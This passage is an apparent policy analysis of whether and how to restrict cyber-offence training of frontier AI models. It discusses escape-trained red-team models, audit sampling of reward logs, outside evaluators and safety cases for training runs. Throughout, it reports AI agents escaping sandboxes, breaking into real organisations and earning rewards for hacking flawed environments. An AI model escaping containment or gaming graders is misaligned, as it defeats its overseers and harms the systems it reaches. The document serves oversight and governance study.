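Another objection is that A keeps improving after B is gone and may one day find holes that B missed. B might stay ahead for a while, since it spends all its remaining training on escapes and A spends almost none. Making a new copy every so often is more reliable but costs more. Even then, B's failure to escape proves only that B couldn't do it. Xiaomi's models still found some ways to cheat after its hack agent had stopped finding new ones.

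The most serious objection is that B might break out of the test and reach real systems. Nothing in its training would make it stop, and it would have a strong habit of breaking into things. Supporters reply that one partly trained model, in an environment built for watching it, is easier to monitor than thousands of agents doing ordinary work. That is true, but a developer can't assume the monitoring will work well. Forlini reports that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the July escape over the weekend of 18 July, more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face began.

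Physical isolation would be safer. The developer could copy the whole sandbox, including servers such as Artifactory, onto machines with no outside connection and link them to a simulated internet. B could then find the flaw but reach only the simulated internet. B would miss any weakness that exists only in the real installation, such as a misconfigured connection, and that kind of mistake caused all four of Anthropic's incidents. The developer would need to check those settings another way.

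The proposal looks worth trying with that isolation. The developer could also use B as the retrained copy for estimating what a thief could achieve, if B's training covered more than escapes. As with Xiaomi's hack agent, the developer would have to keep B's transcripts out of A's training data.

### Who gains from a shortage

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has n exploitable flaws. Defenders find each with probability f and repair a share r of those they find. An attacker then has a probability a of finding and exploiting each flaw that remains. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is

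$$P(\text{breach}) = 1 - \left[1 - a(1 - fr)\right]^n$$

Take 20 flaws, defenders who find 90% of them, and an attacker with a 10% chance on each one left. A limit on training could halve both sides' ability to find flaws, or only the defenders' if attackers get their models elsewhere:

| Chance of a breach | No limit | Limit halves both sides' skill | Limit halves only defenders' skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
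| Defenders repair every flaw they find | 18% | 43% | 68% |
| Defenders repair one in five | 82% | 61% | 85% |

The numbers are only illustrative, and halving the defenders' skill is pessimistic given how well Opus 5 finds flaws. But in the two rows, a limit that affects everyone harms defenders who can repair what they find and protects those who can't keep up, because for the second group the attacker's loss of skill matters more than their own.

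Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in one release. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. While a flaw waits to be fixed, an attacker could find it independently. Hackaday quotes the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, as saying it has seen several cases of a second researcher independently discovering a bug that AI tools had already found.

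When models that are good at hacking are scarce, large firms that still have access gain an advantage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing at its launch as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Those firms could search their products for flaws with a tool that their smaller competitors lacked. Stenberg's project was also supposed to get access, but heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that a third party ran the scan for him after problems with the setup. Access has since widened considerably. Small teams can now apply for a Mythos model, but they still need time to check its findings and fix the flaws.

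Restricting models benefits attackers who don't depend on them. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) summarises two warnings from Google in November. The first was that a suspected Chinese espionage group had exploited an unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix came out. The second was that at least one operation was using an AI agent to turn newly released patches into working attacks without human help. Defenders facing the second kind of attack have to install a patch almost as soon as it appears, and a model's skill at writing exploits won't get it installed.

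More repair capacity would help defenders under either policy. In the example, making every repair instead of one in five cuts the risk from 82% to 18%, with no change in anyone's hacking skill. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Those patches may introduce new faults. Writing them is mostly ordinary programming, which AI developers can keep teaching even if they withhold exploit development.

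## Could a limit on such training be written as a rule and checked?

Anthropic chose to leave cyber training out of Opus 5, and it could make the opposite choice for its next model without telling anyone. A binding rule would remove that choice. To work, the rule would have to distinguish hacking tasks from ordinary programming, and someone outside the company would need a way to check whether the company had followed it.

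### Five candidate rules

The table applies five possible rules to Opus 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some entries are conditional because outsiders don't know exactly which tasks the two companies used.

| Rule | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all cyber training | Search the coding tasks for security work and remove it | The same, and drop any deliberate security tasks | Drop any tasks like those that taught GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities |
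| Ban rewards for exploit development | No change, with room to add bug-finding and patching | Drop any exploit tasks | Drop any exploit tasks but keep bug-finding |
| Allow cyber training only in specialised models with restricted access | No cyber training | Allowed, but not with the same weights on public sale as Fable 5 | No cyber training, though GPT-6 Cyber could have it |
| Allow cyber training once stated safeguards are in place | Allowed after proof of containment and working classifiers | The same, with stricter proof | The same, with stricter proof |
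| Require disclosure only | Publish the kinds and numbers of security tasks | The same | The same |

A ban on all cyber training could allow a model that is good at hacking and forbid a much weaker one. Mythos 5, which wrote a Firefox exploit in 88% of trials, would have complied if Anthropic taught it no more hacking than it says it taught Mythos Preview. Training a much weaker model to look for missing length checks in its own C code would have broken the rule.

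Banning only the rewards for exploit development would leave defenders most of the capabilities they use every day, including finding a flaw, confirming it with a crash and writing the patch. But the ban would have to cover every other kind of training signal too, because the Cyber-Zero models improved without rewards, by imitating recorded solutions.

OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber separately, which fits the rule about specialised models better than Anthropic's practice does. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, so if Mythos 5 had security training, the rule would have required Anthropic to train a second version for the public or keep Fable 5 off the market.

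Making permission depend on safeguards might have been the harshest of the four restrictions in the summer of 2026, although it sounds like the mildest. By August, both companies knew that their models had broken into real organisations during tests, so neither could have shown that its containment worked. But before July, neither had noticed the full extent of the failures, so a regulator relying on their applications would probably have approved the training.

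Disclosure would have shown whether Anthropic deliberately taught Mythos 5 to hack, which outsiders still have to infer from test scores, but on its own it doesn't make any model worse at hacking. A detailed public list might help competitors copy the training, so a developer could publish only the totals and give the list to a regulator.

### What the law asks for now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber offence. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both requirements. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and, for risks from models evading oversight, to some it uses internally. A developer can apparently meet these duties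 by testing a model skilled at hacking and guarding it well, regardless of which tasks it was trained on.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Safety controls are separate from the contents of training.

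Some state officials have gone to court instead. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. If the court agreed, Florida would have a version of the safeguards rule that applied only to OpenAI. thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit.

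The US government's strongest intervention so far restricted access to models. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

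On 26 June the US government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In between, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

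Anthropic's account doesn't mention any demand to change how it trained the models. That is understandable in an emergency, since a company can switch off a model in an evening but may need months to retrain it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The complaint is self-interested but reasonable, because a developer can't plan a training run around a standard that arrives without details on a Friday evening.

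### What counts as cyber training?

Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to the order consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic considers this routine defensive work, but the government saw it as a way to get around the safeguards on a dangerous model. A rule about training would lead to the same disagreement over thousands of tasks.

The AI industry uses the term "cyber" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, gives SWE-bench Verified as an example of a cyber benchmark. The benchmark measures whether models can fix reported bugs in open-source software, and developers mostly use it to test ordinary coding ability. If similar tasks counted as cyber training, a total ban on such training would remove much of what makes a coding model useful.

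Fuzzing is harder to classify than bug-fixing because programmers and attackers both use it to find crashes. Patch-writing no longer looks safely defensive when the task also asks for an input that triggers the flaw. A grader needs that input to check the patch.

A rule could define exploit training by what earns reward, which seems more promising than defining it by subject matter or the developer's purpose. A task would count if an attempt could earn reward by running code or reaching data that the target's security rules should have denied. This would cover privilege escalation and most break-in puzzles, but normally not debugging, fuzzing or patching. A definition based on subject matter would cover all of these, and one based on purpose would let a company describe almost anything as defence.

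The definition would also cover a flawed coding environment. A ban on "deliberate" cyber training would not apply to the spreadsheet task with the blocked files, because nobody set out to teach hacking. Under the grader test, the task becomes exploit training as soon as the grader rewards a break-in. But a developer could then break the law without knowing it, and Xiaomi's experience suggests that even a determined search misses some flaws. A workable rule would penalise a company for failing to search for such rewards, or for keeping the resulting weights after finding them, but not for an occasional accidental reward.

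There are still steps between a crash and a finished exploit. A developer could reward the model for building exploit primitives and stop just short of code execution. The rule would have to specify whether it covers that intermediate step, and security specialists would need to revise the wording as attack techniques change.

Rules that depend on a level of danger have a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies define their thresholds as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to attackers, with no agreement on how much help that is. It also found limited agreement on what counts as a well-protected target. A company can use such terms because it interprets them itself, but a regulator would need numbers or worked examples to enforce them.

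### What an outside checker could see

Checking would naturally start with a list of RL environments showing each task, its supplier and its grader's code. A checker could then quickly spot an order for tasks that train browser exploits. The list needs the grader's code because a task named "memory debugging" could reward the model either for patching a bug or for using it to take over a program. Even a complete list wouldn't reveal holes in the environments that nobody had found. It would also leave out demonstrations, pretraining text and anything the model learned by imitating another model.

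Reward logs show what the developer actually paid for, including accidental break-ins. The checker can't read millions of attempts, but a random sample goes a long way against a deliberate programme. If a share f of attempts involves rewarded hacking and the checker examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

Cyber tasks made up 4% of Xiaomi's RL mixture. At that share, a checker who sampled 100 attempts at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one cyber task. Successful sandbox escapes occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's episodes, so a random sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including one. The checker would need to sample about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

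A checker also has to recognise the hacking in each transcript. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A checker looking for rare accidental rewards would probably have to rely heavily on AI agents too.

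A company could also edit the logs or leave a run out of them. OpenAI has recommended storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, mainly to help investigate incidents. Inspectors could use the same records, and could check for large omissions by comparing the number of logged attempts with the computing power the run used.

Published dataset summaries give much less detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 is eight pages long and follows a European form. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including "software code" and "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. The private datasets Anthropic obtained from other companies cover "diverse domains and content types".

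The summary doesn't mention security tasks, RL environments or what the rewards were for. In the box for other relevant information about data processing, Anthropic wrote "Not applicable". Anthropic could have published the same summary even if it had bought 10,000 exploit environments a month.

The form's questions are mostly about where data came from and whether the company respected copyright. According to Anthropic's answers, some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that were not on the market. Those may have included models that were better at hacking. Anthropic may also train on coding sessions from users who allow it, and some of those users presumably do security work.

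Anthropic could make the form much more informative by adding a few lines on how many environments reward a crash, an exploit or unauthorised access, what share of RL attempts take place in them, and whether it filtered attack material from the training text. A checker with access to the logs could then test the figures.

Capability tests don't depend on a company's records, but they can't show which training produced a score. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5's training is true, an inspector who treated the model's jump on ExploitBench as proof of a breach would have accused the company wrongly. A small model trained only on exploits could also score below a large model trained on none. Tests are more useful for deciding which training logs to inspect first.

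### Who gets to look

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi goes through the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

METR's assignment comes closest to what a check on cyber rewards would require. METR may sample checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run to date. But its task is to look for misaligned behaviour, so it would have no reason to count exploit tasks that the model carried out as instructed.

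Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of their questions is whether training rewards subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. That could expose rewarded sandbox escapes, but it wouldn't cover a properly isolated browser exploit.

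Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four assignments is to find out how much hacking OpenAI teaches its models.

The publication terms are better than the scope. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. An inspector enforcing a training rule would need at least the same right to explain what is missing, because a finding of no exploit rewards is weak evidence if the company chose which logs the inspector saw.

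Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises the company for deciding which staff some assessors may speak to. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise, because the pilots are brief, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and nobody is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think it has retreated from the promise.

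Anthropic plans to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and to describe the process in its risk reports. This process would need only a small extension to check a limit on cyber training, because reviewers could also count the cyber tasks in the sample. Someone outside the company would still need to check that count.

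Governments could carry out the inspections themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Inspectors would also have fewer laboratories' logs to read. But they would have to understand grader code and protect what they saw, because a collection of working exploit environments would be valuable to steal.

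### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI has proposed a form of the safeguards rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, which already use them.

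Several of OpenAI's guidelines address accidental hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and monitors that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also wants to find security holes in its sandboxes by attacking them with model checkpoints from frontier training runs.

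In a safety case for a training run with many exploit tasks, a developer would argue that the model can't reach real systems and that monitors would catch any attempt. That argument could succeed even if the training made the model far better at hacking. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment, so they don't require the developer to consider what customers, or anyone who stole the model, might do with that skill.

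This omission partly reflects how safety engineers usually work. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they begin by drawing a boundary around the system and normally consider harm from its intended use, not adversarial use. Misuse of a hacking model is adversarial use, so this approach leaves it out. The choice of boundary also matters, because a safety argument that covered only OpenAI's sandbox would have missed the package server through which the company's agents escaped in July.

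Under the guidelines, OpenAI's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve each run. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff. He also wants an attempted break-in to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That seems right for a rule about cyber training, since a blocked attempt is evidence about what the rewards have taught the model.

Outsiders should test such arguments, and their findings at OpenAI have already shown why. OpenAI resumed its frontier RL on 1 October, and later that month METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases, cut frontier training off from the live internet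 and made each new stage depend on a safety review. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A ban on all cyber training would allow those tests only if OpenAI never trained a model on the transcripts.

OpenAI now wants its competitors to accept similar conditions. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed limits on ability. OpenAI suggests that the first check measure how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the threshold or how developers would meet it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could specify such details.

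OpenAI proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as one measure for the limits. A limit based on general ability would avoid the argument over which tasks count as hacking. It would also treat two equally able models the same, even if one developer had rewarded exploits and the other had not.
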